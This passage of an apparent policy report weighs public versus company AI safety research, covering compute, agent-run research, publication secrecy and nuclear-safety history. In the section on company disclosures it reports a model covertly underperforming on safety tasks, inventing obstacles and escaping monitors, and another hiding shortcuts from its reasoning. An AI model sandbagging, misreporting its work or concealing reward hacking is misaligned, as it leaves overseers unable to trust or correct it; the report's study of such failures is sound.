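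Public machines are much smaller than the largest company clusters. The largest known public one for AI in May 2025 was El Capitan, which the US Energy Department uses mainly for nuclear weapons work at Livermore. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* puts it at less than a quarter of the performance of Colossus, then the largest company cluster. Colossus had the equivalent of about 200,000 H100 chips, so El Capitan had the equivalent of fewer than about 50,000. In October 2025 the department announced a much larger machine, Solstice, with 100,000 newer Nvidia chips.

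The EU's supercomputing body, EuroHPC, paid for half of JUPITER, a German machine with about 24,000 chips, each roughly equal to an H100. Britain's Isambard-AI has about 5,400 chips of the same type. The US National Science Foundation leads the National AI Research Resource, which pools time on government and company machines and awards it to research projects. Kelley (2026) reports in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* that the foundation launched a center in September 2026 to expand access to the resource.

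| Owner or site | H100 equivalents | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, all sites | About 1.7 million | End of 2025 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,475,000 | 2026 |
| Stargate Abilene (used by OpenAI) | 1,019,000 | 2026 |
| Anthropic, all sites | 1 million or more | End of 2025 |
| Five EU "gigafactories" together | At least 500,000 | Planned |
| Solstice (US Energy Department) | Roughly 250,000 | Planned |
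| El Capitan (US Energy Department) | Under 50,000 | May 2025 |
| JUPITER (EuroHPC) | About 24,000 | 2025 |
| Isambard-AI (UK) | About 5,400 | 2025 |

The figures for the two largest sites are rough estimates from Epoch AI, which has published two estimates of the power Colossus 2 draws, 1,246 megawatts and, in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), 946 megawatts. If the lower figure is right and the site's computing power is proportionally smaller, Colossus 2 has about 1.1 million H100 equivalents. That is still more than 20 times the computing power of El Capitan and about 200 times that of Isambard-AI.

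This comparison understates the public side's position in safety research, because companies use most of their chips to serve customers and improve their models. By Gan's figures, Anthropic uses at most about 4 percent of its computing power for safety. Four percent of 1 million H100 equivalents is 40,000, less than twice the size of JUPITER. A public network with a large machine to itself could have matched that at the end of 2025, but public machines also serve physicists, climate scientists and many others. If Anthropic's computing power has grown fourfold since then, the same share would now be about 160,000 H100 equivalents.

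Testing a model takes far less computing power than training one. One attempt at the UK institute's network attack test cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so even a small institute can afford hundreds of attempts.

### When AI agents do the research

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which AI agents did alignment research on small open models. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

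A public lab could have studied the same small models, but it would have needed good agents. Until now, labs wanted access to frontier models mainly to study them, but with automation they also want to use them to carry out research. A company can use its newest model for safety research before anyone outside can, and can quickly check whether a method that works on a small model also works on a large one. A public lab has to buy its agents from that company, on terms that the company or the White House can change, or use open models that are several months behind.

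Suppose a lab runs 1,000 agents every day of the year, and each uses as much computing power a day as one attempt at the network attack. At the prices above from the UK institute's tests, the yearly bill would be about $31 million with Opus 4.6, $17 million with GLM-5.2 and $430,000 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The highest of these is about a third of the UK institute's budget. The chips for the agents' experiments would cost extra.

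The supply of chips may soon limit research output more than the number of staff does. In a hypothetical lab, 100 researchers can each check two finished projects a week, or about 10,000 a year in total. Each project needs 1,000 days of work by one chip. A machine the size of Isambard-AI could support only about 2,000 projects a year, so hiring more researchers would not increase output. With 40,000 chips, the lab could run about 14,600 projects a year, and the researchers' time would become the limit.

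People are still needed because models are poor judges of research. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with expert labels 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans and 50 percent for guessing. With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would score 60 percent or more about one time in thirty. Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance.

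So far, agents have done well on problems where a method's success can be measured with a number. A public lab with chips and good agents could do a lot of this work with a small staff. It would still need experienced people to decide which problems are worth solving, and companies pay those people the most.

Automation could also reduce displaced work, D, because a lab that adds agents does not take anyone from a company's safety team. The lab would still compete with other safety researchers for chips, and Epoch AI reports that the price of renting them rose by about 30 percent in early 2026. But 40,000 H100 equivalents would be about 0.25 percent of the roughly 16 million in operation worldwide at the end of 2025, so the effect on those researchers would be tiny.

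### Should public labs build frontier models?

A public lab that trained its own frontier model would not have to ask a company for access to one. Supporters can point to September 2026, when a request from one foreign government was enough to cut off access for the best-funded institute of its kind. They can also argue that even friendly companies decide what outsiders see and for how long. METR, for example, got 10 days. Such a lab could give other researchers the copies of the model it saved during training.

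Cost is the most obvious objection. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026. The Centre for Future Generations' whole three-year plan would cost less than this amount, even at $1.20 to the euro.

The EU is trying to close such a gap with five planned gigafactories, each with at least 100,000 H100 equivalents for training and running frontier models. A €20 billion fund would cover about a third of the construction cost, according to interface, a European think tank that questions how much weight the EU puts on expanding computing power. That implies a total of about €60 billion, and whoever provides the rest will probably want paying customers. Safety research would then compete with commercial use for time on these machines.

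Delay widens the gap. Epoch AI found that the record for the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continues, the record will grow about elevenfold in two years. A government that decided today to match the largest cluster and opened its own two years later would then have about 9 percent of the computing power of the largest one. A minimum-size gigafactory would have equaled the record in September 2024.

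Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier with far fewer chips than the American companies, and a well-run public lab might do the same. But anyone can already download a model of that quality for free, so the lab would gain little in capability by spending billions to build its own. The case for building one would rest on what researchers could learn from having the training data, the copies of the model saved during training, and control of the training process.

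Opponents also worry that a public lab with its own model could push companies to move faster, and that ministers would press the lab to show that its model was as good as theirs. The lab could also lose its existing access to companies' unreleased models. Companies now let the UK institute test these models partly because it does not sell or build a competing product.

Brundage and Belfield propose merging existing projects into one to avoid adding a competitor. This answers the objection about the race, but it requires the consent of companies that are growing several times larger each year. It also requires the consent of the US government, which in September was reluctant even to let an ally test the companies' models.

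A public lab can get some of the benefits much more cheaply by training smaller models and publishing everything about them. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing center released Apertus, a language model with up to 70 billion parameters, along with its training methods and copies saved during training. Researchers can use such a model to study how a harmful behavior develops, or whether removing some of the training data prevents it. They would still need a company's help to find out whether their results hold for a frontier model.

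## Trade secrets, classification and what gets published

A safety finding helps other people only if it is released to them. Managers and lawyers decide how much a company releases, while ministers and security officials can overrule a public lab's scientists on what to release. These decisions determine the released share, r in the first section's formula. A public lab that tests companies' unreleased models has to respect the companies' trade secrets and the government's security rules.

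### How a company decides

A researcher who joins an AI company usually signs a confidentiality agreement that covers almost everything they learn there. When a team wants to publish a paper, it sends a draft to managers, and often to lawyers and communications staff. These reviewers look for details that would help a rival, inventions worth patenting and information that could help someone misuse a model. They can approve the draft, ask for changes, delay publication or refuse it.

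A researcher can argue with these reviewers but can't appeal to anyone outside the company. Researchers who quit are still bound by confidentiality. OpenAI also used to ask departing staff to promise never to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped these terms after Vox revealed them in May 2024.

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information with no time limit, as long as its secrecy has economic value and the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. But the law does not stop others from discovering the same information independently and publishing it. It also protects employees who report suspected crimes to the government in confidence. In 2025 California passed a law that requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and a report on each new frontier model, although they can remove trade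 secrets and details that would endanger the public.

Some companies have also used publication review to protect their image or their lead over rivals. Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had added an extra review for papers on sensitive topics and told some authors to "strike a positive tone". In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. One researcher said the company had blocked a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because it might look like an attack on a competitor. A person close to Google DeepMind denied that it blocks papers on security flaws, and said it publishes them after giving the developer a chance to fix the flaws.

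OpenAI has held back a safeguard as well. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that the company had debated for about two years whether to release a tool that could identify ChatGPT's text with 99.9 percent certainty, and that the tool had been ready for about a year. In an OpenAI survey, nearly a third of users had said they would use ChatGPT less if it marked its text and a rival did not. The company said it also worried about the effect on people who don't write in their native language.

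Outsiders often can't tell whether a company is withholding research for commercial reasons or for safety. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training method, and cited both competition and safety. Outsiders also can't count the papers that managers blocked, so they don't know what share of their research the companies publish.

Delay reduces the value of a safety finding even if a company eventually publishes it. Suppose a finding loses half its usefulness every year because models change. A six-month delay then removes about 29 percent of its value. A company that publishes 80 percent of its findings after six months delivers 0.80 × 0.71 = 57 percent of their total value, slightly less than a lab that publishes 60 percent of its findings immediately.

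### How a government decides

A 2009 executive order sets the rules for most American national-security secrets. Only officials with special authority can classify new information. They must find that the information belongs to one of eight categories, such as military plans or weaknesses in infrastructure, and that its release would damage national security in a way they can describe. They then choose one of three levels, from confidential to top secret, and set a date for the secrecy to end. Most historically valuable records lose their classification automatically after 25 years, but agencies can keep some secret for 50 years or longer.

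To read classified research, a person needs a security clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need to know", meaning that their job requires that particular information. A researcher with a top-secret clearance may therefore have no right to see a colleague's results. People who have had access must also submit to the government for review any later writing that might contain secrets, even after they leave the job.

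Staff who think officials have wrongly classified something can challenge the decision, and members of the public can ask for a review. Both can appeal to an interagency panel. The order forbids officials to use classification to hide mistakes or avoid embarrassment, and it exempts basic research with no clear connection to national security. But few people outside the government can check whether officials obey these rules. In the 1960s, for example, the US Atomic Energy Commission kept unwelcome estimates of reactor accidents from the public.

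Nuclear-weapons information falls under a stricter law, the Atomic Energy Act. Data on how to design or make nuclear weapons are secret from the moment someone produces the data, even if no official has classified them. In 1979 the government used this law to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb by a journalist with no security clearance. The government dropped the case after others published similar information, so no higher court decided whether the rule can bind people who never had access to government secrets.

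This secrecy has no end date. Anyone can ask the Department of Energy to lift it, but the department, in some cases together with the Department of Defense, must first conclude that release would not pose an undue risk. The law would cover an AI lab's test results if a model produced a workable weapon design.

CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires that results "be published or otherwise made generally available". Research teams still check their results in private and keep some raw data to themselves for several years, but no director or single government can cancel the duty to publish. CERN's members could easily accept this duty because particle physics gave them few results that an enemy could use. A treaty for public AI labs would probably need an exception for dangerous findings, and governments might then use it to withhold much more.

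| | Company research | Classified research (US) | Nuclear-weapons data (US) | CERN research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Managers and lawyers | Authorized officials | Congress, by law; officials can lift the secrecy | Research teams, under a treaty duty to publish |
| Reason for secrecy | Profit, reputation or risk of misuse | Describable damage to national security | The subject itself | Time to check and analyze results |
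| Appeal | Inside the company only | Panel from several agencies | Request to the Department of Energy | Within the organization |
| How long | As long as the secret keeps its value | Often up to 25 years, sometimes longer | Until officials lift it | Usually months for papers, years for raw data |

### The American center's halt

The US center's record shows that a public lab can do a lot of testing and publish very little of it. In May 2026, NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. That total counts completed tests, whether or not their results were published.

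By then the center had published five evaluations of particular companies' models. They were the two joint tests with the British institute in late 2024, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* in September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* two months later, and the report on DeepSeek V4 Pro. If all five belong to the 40, the public could read roughly one evaluation in eight. But NIST gave the figure while describing its agreements with American developers. If the 40 include only tests under such agreements, the public could read only the two joint tests, or 5 percent.

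Both of those reports came out before President Trump took office in January 2025. The center therefore published very little about American models even before anyone ordered it to stop. Trade secrets are one likely reason, since it is a crime for federal employees to reveal a company's confidential business information without permission.

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It told the treasury secretary, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the head of another security agency to set up a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. The NSA director decides when the government may share the results with developers and researchers.

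A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told the center to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the Journal's account, which relied on unnamed sources. The instruction followed growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Some others in the administration thought the order gave a new group work the center was already doing.

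According to the Journal, officials told the center to stop issuing reports but did not say they had classified them. This gave the center's staff fewer protections than classification would have. A classified report has a classification level, normally a release date, and a panel that can hear appeals. A report that an agency doesn't issue has none of these, although outsiders can request it under the Freedom of Information Act and sue if the agency refuses.

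Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican from North Carolina, objected in a June 26 letter to Cairncross and the White House science adviser. He supported the NSA's role and accepted that some results might have to stay secret, but asked the administration to let the center publish "to the extent possible". He argued that publishing findings helps other researchers, and that the center had warned American businesses about unsafe Chinese models through its reports on DeepSeek.

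The center still published some assessments. NIST (2026) released its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on July 17, and a joint British and American assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, followed six days later. UK AISI and CAISI reported how far Kimi K3 was behind "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" but did not name those models, so readers could not learn which American model was the most dangerous.

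The center has also kept publishing advice on methods. In November NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asked for comments on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the help a model gives people beyond what they could do without it. "SI" stands for super intelligence. The center still releases guidance and tests of Chinese models but no longer publishes reports on named American ones, so ABC News's statement that it "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad.

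The security argument does not explain all the gaps. In August Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies the Chinese Communist Party, wrote that the center had reportedly stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Such findings, for example that a chatbot avoids criticizing Beijing, would be of little use to a hacker. Under the administration's own AI plan, the center was supposed to study these subjects and publish the results where appropriate.

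The rules for testing are secret too. On August 3 the White House announced that it had finished a voluntary testing framework, but it did not release the document, the measures it would use or a starting date (Sherri Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration then declined to hand over key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

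Scientists at the Commerce Department, which includes the center, also have less protection than they did. On August 19 the department removed from its scientific integrity policy a commitment to guard against the suppression, delay or alteration of data, according to a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026). The letter is mainly about economic and census statistics, but the policy covers the whole department.

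The center's unpublished work may still do some good. Its agreements let it tell a company about a flaw in time to fix it, and a finding that reaches the right engineers counts toward r. But outsiders can't check whether this happens. Transformer found that OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable credited the British institute with finding several weaknesses and the American center with none.

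### The British institute

The UK AI Security Institute also began by sharing most of its results only with the government and the companies. When it published its first test results in May 2024, it identified five models only by color. It has since become more open, naming models in its joint reports and its studies of open-weight models. But its July 2026 comparison of open and closed models drew partly on internal tests from 2025, so some of those results were at least half a year old when published.

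Many of the institute's findings on closed models still reach the public through the companies' documents, and the companies decide how much detail to include. This arrangement gets flaws fixed quickly, but it makes the institute's reporting depend partly on the companies it tests.

The British institute publishes more than the American center mainly because ministers have allowed it to. A minister could still give it the same order the American center received. To be better protected, a network would need a duty to publish in its founding law or treaty.

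### What companies have revealed about themselves

In the same months, companies published some unflattering findings about their own models. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described failures in a model that could work on a task for a long time. The company's tests before internal use had missed these failures. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and better monitoring, and then restored access for a limited group.

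OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, from November 2026, was more worrying. Staff had noticed that GPT-6 Astra abandoned working solutions and invented obstacles during some safety research. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks, presented either as safety research or as work to make AI more capable. Astra completed less of the work when it was presented as safety research. It didn't tell users that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to detect this.

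An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown almost no such gap. In Astra the gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers. The poor work was associated with the model's ethical doubts about tasks such as teaching other models to evade monitors, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. It thought an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of these cases.

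Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) reported that during training, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working out an answer. The model then discussed shortcuts less often in its reasoning, but more often took them without mentioning them. Someone who read only the reasoning might have wrongly concluded that the model had become more honest.

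A public lab without access to training records could not have made either discovery in full. As a customer, it might have noticed that Astra did poor work on safety tasks, but it could not have seen the gap grow during training or traced Gemini's failure to report its shortcuts to a misplaced penalty. Companies have this kind of evidence about every frontier model they train, so even with a small r they can publish very valuable work.

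These disclosures also show that companies sometimes publish their failures despite commercial reasons to keep them secret. A company may do so because its researchers insist, because it wants rivals to avoid the same mistake, or because it hopes to look trustworthy. It can also wait until it has a fix to announce. Three public reports are little help in estimating how much companies hide without a list of the failures they kept to themselves.

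### What wartime secrecy did to invention

The best evidence on the harm from government secrecy comes from *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019), a study of patents by the economist Daniel Gross. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office issued secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications. An order halted the application and barred the inventor from describing the invention to others or applying for patents abroad. The orders were most common in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. The government lifted nearly all the orders at once when the war ended.

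Gross could therefore compare fields with many orders and fields with few, before and after the program. In simplified form, such a comparison estimates

effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)

where A is the number of patents that firms file in heavily affected fields, B is the number in other fields, and 0 and 1 stand for the periods before and after the orders. Subtracting the change in B removes anything that affected all fields equally, such as a general rise in research after the war.

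He found that firms shifted their patenting away from the affected fields, and that the effect lasted until at least 1960, about fifteen years after most of the orders ended. Secrecy also limited the commercial use of inventions and led to fewer later inventions that built on them. The orders did seem to keep sensitive technology out of public view, as intended.

This suggests that secrecy can do more harm than the first section's formula accounts for. If a public lab hides a method for detecting deceptive models, other researchers can't use it or build on it. Some may move to subjects they can discuss freely. Secrecy would then reduce productivity outside the lab as well as the lab's own r.

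Some of the later difference may have come from the end of the war, because officials chose which inventions to hide and probably picked fields where military demand was already changing quickly. The comparison also overstates the loss when firms moved their work to other fields. If a firm had filed 100 patents in each of two fields and moved 10 from one to the other, the formula would show an effect of −20 even though the firm's total had not changed.

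Patents also differ from safety research because a firm that cannot sell or license an invention has good reason to leave the field, while a scientist on a government salary does not lose income this way. On the other hand, Gross studied orders that mostly lasted a few years. Classification can last for decades, and AI methods go out of date much faster than radar did.

### Findings that would help attackers

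Some safety findings should stay secret, at least for a while. If a lab finds a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards against biological weapons, publishing it would help attackers before the company could fix the flaw. A detailed report on which model is best at hacking power stations would help criminals choose one. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, so the danger can last indefinitely.

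Publishing a test's questions can also ruin the test. The questions may end up in the training data of later models, which can then score well without having the skill the test is meant to measure. This is a reason to withhold the questions, but not the results.

The US center and Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data, have done roughly this. In October they introduced DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or harmful purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models and published the main results, but withheld the test data from model developers. The models were right about half the time, and the best about 67 percent of the time. They usually answered even when they recognized that a question could have a harmful use. Other labs can act on that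 finding without seeing the questions.

Some developers release models in stages for similar reasons. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the Chinese company Z.ai published its new model's scores on two hacking tests but held back the weights for two weeks so that vetted security partners could examine the model. OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organizations to register before they can use the companies' strongest hacking models. Two weeks is long enough to repair some software but far too short to prepare every hospital or water company.

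Staged sharing can work even with nuclear information. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency in charge of nuclear weapons, on a filter for dangerous questions. The agency wrote a list of warning signs that it could safely share with the company's technical staff. Anthropic's engineers used the list to build the filter without needing to know how to make a bomb, and the company published an account of the project in 2025.

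Such schemes need fair rules about who gets access. Under the June order, "trusted partners" can use powerful new models early, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the government has published no criteria for choosing them. The NSA's director helps set the standard for a "covered" frontier model and also decides which models meet it. The federation proposes that independent, federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, and that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners. The centers' contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. The extra check would take time and money, but these centers already have secure buildings and cleared staff.

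A publication deadline would also help. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix one before publishing the details. Anyone who wants more secrecy has to ask for it before the deadline. A public AI network could use the same rule for most of its findings, with a longer delay for weaknesses that nobody can repair.

Suppose a lab has 100 findings of equal value. It publishes 70 at once and 20 after 90 days, to allow for repairs, and shares the last 10 only with vetted researchers, who can get half of their value. If findings lose half their usefulness each year, the lab delivers about 70 + 17 + 5 = 92 percent of the total value. If an official instead blocks everything because 10 of the findings are dangerous, the lab delivers nothing. These numbers are invented, and vetting would take staff time, but most of the value lost by blocking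 everything comes from the 90 findings that could have been published safely.

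## The nuclear laboratories' record on safety

American public laboratories have studied nuclear safety since the 1940s, first in weapons and then in reactors. The weapons laboratories invented good protections, but the armed forces took years to install them. Reactor researchers at Oak Ridge and in Idaho had a harder time because the agency that paid them was also promoting the reactors they had doubts about.

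### Preventing an accidental explosion

Three contractor-run national labs design American nuclear weapons. Los Alamos and Livermore design the nuclear explosive, and Sandia designs the parts that prepare and fire it. A weapon has to work whenever the president orders its use and must never explode at any other time. These aims conflict because backup batteries and circuits, which make a dud less likely, also give stray current more ways to set the weapon off.

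For years the labs worried more about duds than about safety. Sandia began building up a group of reliability specialists in 1951. In the mid-1960s Tom Brumleve, a Sandia engineer, wrote a memo called "Let's Get Serious About Nuclear Safety", which pointed out that far fewer people were assessing safety. Managers withdrew the memo and kept one copy on file, according to *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001). William Stevens was the first head of Sandia's nuclear safety department, as PBS's *The Accident Report* notes, so he saw many of these events himself but also took sides in them. He thought the memo was unfair to Sandia but wrote that it had prompted a lot of debate there.

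Accidents strengthened Brumleve's case. In 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Parker Jones, a Sandia safety supervisor, later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had kept one of them from exploding. Another bomber collided with its tanker plane over Palomares, Spain, in 1966, and a third crashed on the ice near Thule, Greenland, in January 1968. At Palomares and Thule, conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium. A month after the Thule crash, Sandia's managers held what Stevens believed was their first review of nuclear safety.

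That March, Carl Walske, the Pentagon official who handled atomic weapons, set new limits on the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion. The old limit was one in a million, but the rules did not say whether this applied to each weapon, to each year or to the whole stockpile. If it applied to each weapon, and the country had about 10,000 of them, the total risk was

10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/100

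Walske thought no politician could accept that. He set the limit at one in a billion over each weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, which brought the total for 10,000 weapons down to one in 100,000. For each accident involving a weapon, such as a fire or a crash, the limit was one in a million.

By 1972, Sandia had a design to meet the accident limit. It seals off the parts that detonate the weapon behind two "strong links", switches that close only when they receive a particular signal. One needs a code from the operator and the other needs the motion of a real flight. The design also has a "weak link", a part the weapon needs to detonate, which fails in a fire before the strong links do. If each strong link fails in fewer than one accident in 1,000, and the two fail independently, both will fail in fewer than one accident in a million.

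Los Alamos and Livermore developed an "insensitive" explosive that is very hard to set off by fire or impact, so a plane crash is much less likely to scatter a warhead's plutonium. It has only about two thirds of the energy of ordinary explosives, pound for pound, so a warhead that uses it has to be heavier or less powerful.

### Sixteen years of warnings about one missile

New bombs could include the new design, but thousands of older ones lacked it. By late 1973 Bob Peurifoy, a Sandia director, had concluded that the older bombs on aircraft needed urgent changes. He had once refused to approve a report by Brumleve for publication, but he became Sandia's main advocate for safety.

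His team presented the plan to Sandia's top managers in February 1974. Some were indifferent, and two vice presidents argued against it, saying that modifying old bombs would suggest Sandia had made mistakes, that new weapons would replace the old ones, and that the money would be better spent on research. One of the two, Al Narath, became Sandia's president in 1989.

Peurifoy's superior, Glenn Fowler, sent the proposal to Washington that November anyway. He recommended retiring or modifying seven types of weapon and replacing four others. Until that was done, he wrote, aircraft on alert should carry these weapons only on missions "absolutely required for national security reasons". Military and civilian officials responded by asking for detailed studies of each weapon. Two of them visited Sandia and saw an exhibit of circuit boards that had burned in accidents and tests. Stevens heard that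 both reacted angrily. Sandia had shown the exhibit to about 5,000 people by 1990.

In 1985 a presidential task group found it "distressing" that the government had known how to improve the stockpile in 1973 but had not begun modifying weapons until 1984. Its comment appears in the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), usually called the Drell report after the panel's chair, the physicist Sidney Drell. A new safety design first entered service in 1977, in a new bomb. By about 1990, 52 percent of the stockpile had that design and 25 percent had insensitive explosives.

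The slowest case was the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that bombers carried while on alert at their bases. The fear was that an engine fire or a runway crash could spread plutonium or even cause a nuclear explosion. In February 1988 Peurifoy invited senior officials to a briefing about such weapons and got no reply. In April 1989 Senator John Glenn, in New Mexico to campaign for a colleague, heard Peurifoy speak at Sandia and offered to raise the matter with the energy secretary.

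The Washington Post reported the dispute on May 25, 1990, and in June Defense Secretary Dick Cheney had the missiles removed from bombers on alert. Stevens credited the removal to persistent individuals, a chance visit by a senator and a leak to a newspaper, rather than to the laboratories' directors. Sandia's president had sent a letter of concern in 1989, but he had softened it and addressed it to a lower-ranking official than his staff advised.

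Other safety measures progressed much faster. In December 1960 a group from Congress, with the Los Alamos physicist Harold Agnew, found American bombs on allied aircraft in Europe with very little to stop someone from taking them. Sandia National Laboratories recounts that it developed a coded lock, the permissive action link, and that its president dealt directly with the White House about it. President Kennedy ordered the locks for weapons in Europe in June 1962. Many officers disliked them. Stevens recalled that a Livermore scientist who argued for better locks could not get clearance to join a tour of sites in Europe.

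In 1973, Stevens and others began a study of how the energy agency transported its own weapons. They found that most of the serious risk in air transport came from crashes during takeoff and landing. The agency soon stopped its air shipments and bought special trailers. In 1990, the Defense Department was still flying weapons without a comparable rule.

| Safety measure | Who had to act | Time taken |
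|---|---|---|
| Coded locks for weapons in Europe | The president | 18 months from the visit to the order |
| End of the energy agency's air shipments | The agency itself | Soon after its study |
| New safety design in a new bomb | The labs, the energy agency and the Air Force | 5 years |
| First changes to older bombs | The defense and energy departments | 11 years |
| SRAM-A off waiting bombers | The defense secretary | 16 years from Fowler's letter |

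Safety measures were delayed when the armed forces had to accept some burden or inconvenience, and the difficulty of the research had little to do with it. Progress was fast when the president was interested or when the agency that paid for a study could act on it alone.

The Drell panel reported that Cold War military planners wanted the most explosive power for the least weight, and the longest range. They put money into new weapons and expected the old ones to retire soon. In 1983 they chose ordinary explosives for the Navy's new Trident missile because insensitive explosives would have meant carrying seven warheads instead of eight, using less powerful ones, or giving up perhaps 10 percent of the range. They also judged that the added safety would be very small, because submarines and their bases are well isolated.

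### Why the weapons labs did the work

Accidents prompted the research, and Sandia National Laboratories itself traces the new design to incidents in the 1950s and 1960s. But the Drell panel found no damaging accident after 1968, when the Air Force stopped flying armed bombers on constant alert. Ending those flights probably reduced the danger sooner than any new device did. For the next two decades, advocates such as Peurifoy had to base their case on tests and old accidents.

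They could do so partly because Sandia gave safety staff some independence. By 1969 it had set up a separate group to assess the safety of weapon designs. Civilian members of the military's safety committees could also file minority opinions, and they filed dozens. In 1970 Richard Shay, a civilian, and two members from military agencies warned in one review that a crew member could tamper with the launch system of a Polaris missile. The two military members withdrew their support after the Navy proposed some immediate fixes. With help from Sandia's metals experts, Shay showed how easily the tampering could happen, and the Navy had to make changes that cost millions of dollars.

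Steady funding helped too. Stevens wrote that money for weapons research stayed fairly constant for decades, so engineers expected to spend their careers at Sandia and to answer for old designs. Military officers changed jobs every few years, so Peurifoy could outlast most of the officials who put him off, something few researchers on two-year contracts could do.

Rivalry between Los Alamos and Livermore did less for safety than one might expect. By Stevens's account, designs had to meet the agreed safety limits but earned no reward for being safer than that, and competing designs were then chosen on cost, size and weight. The Drell panel wanted to use the rivalry differently, with each lab leading a "red team" to look for faults in the other's designs. It also wanted the labs' directors to have direct access to the defense and energy secretaries on safety, and argued that in a dispute the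 burden should be on proving a weapon safe.

According to *Schlosser 2013*, an entry in The President and the Bomb's online bibliography, journalist Eric Schlosser takes a similar view of who resisted in *Command and Control* (2013), arguing that the Air Force systematically understated the dangers. He gives Sandia's engineers much of the credit for improvements. But in Stevens's history, Sandia's own managers were the first to turn down Peurifoy's plan.

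The labs also had an interest in how the country solved the safety problem, because new warhead designs and nuclear tests were their main business and safety was a respectable reason for both. In 1991 Ray Kidder, a Livermore physicist, graded the safety of the stockpile for Congress and examined how many nuclear tests the improvements would need. *Nuclear warhead safety* (1991) reprinted his grades. According to the Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, the Drell panel's concerns had mostly gone away by the mid-1990s, largely because the United States had retired the older weapons. A lab that builds a technology may prefer developing a safer new version to reducing how much of the technology exists.

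### The accident study that the AEC did not publish

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ran the weapons labs from 1947. A 1954 law also made it responsible for both encouraging private companies to build nuclear power plants and regulating those plants.

In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated for the Atomic Energy Commission how much harm a reactor accident could do. Its report, WASH-740, gave a worst case of 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. Congress used the report that year when it limited the nuclear industry's liability and promised government money for victims. The total available for one accident was $560 million, 8 percent of the worst-case property damage.

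The liability law needed renewing in the mid-1960s, and by then companies were ordering much larger reactors. Brookhaven's researchers began updating the earlier study in 1964. In their working papers, they estimated about 45,000 deaths in the worst case. The AEC never completed or published the update. In a 1965 letter, it told Congress that damage could be greater than the earlier study had estimated, but left out the numbers. It released the papers in 1973, under threat of a lawsuit.

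The AEC had a reasonable objection to the figure. The worst case assumed that nearly every protection failed and that the wind blew toward a city, and nobody could say how unlikely that was. But officials could have published the estimate with that warning and paid for research into how likely the worst case was. They did not start a full study of that probability until 1972.

### The dispute over emergency cooling

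A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, because the radioactive material in the fuel continues to decay. In the first seconds this heat is about 7 percent of full power, or roughly 200 megawatts in a large plant. If a main pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, emergency pumps have to flood the core within a minute or so, or the fuel may melt.
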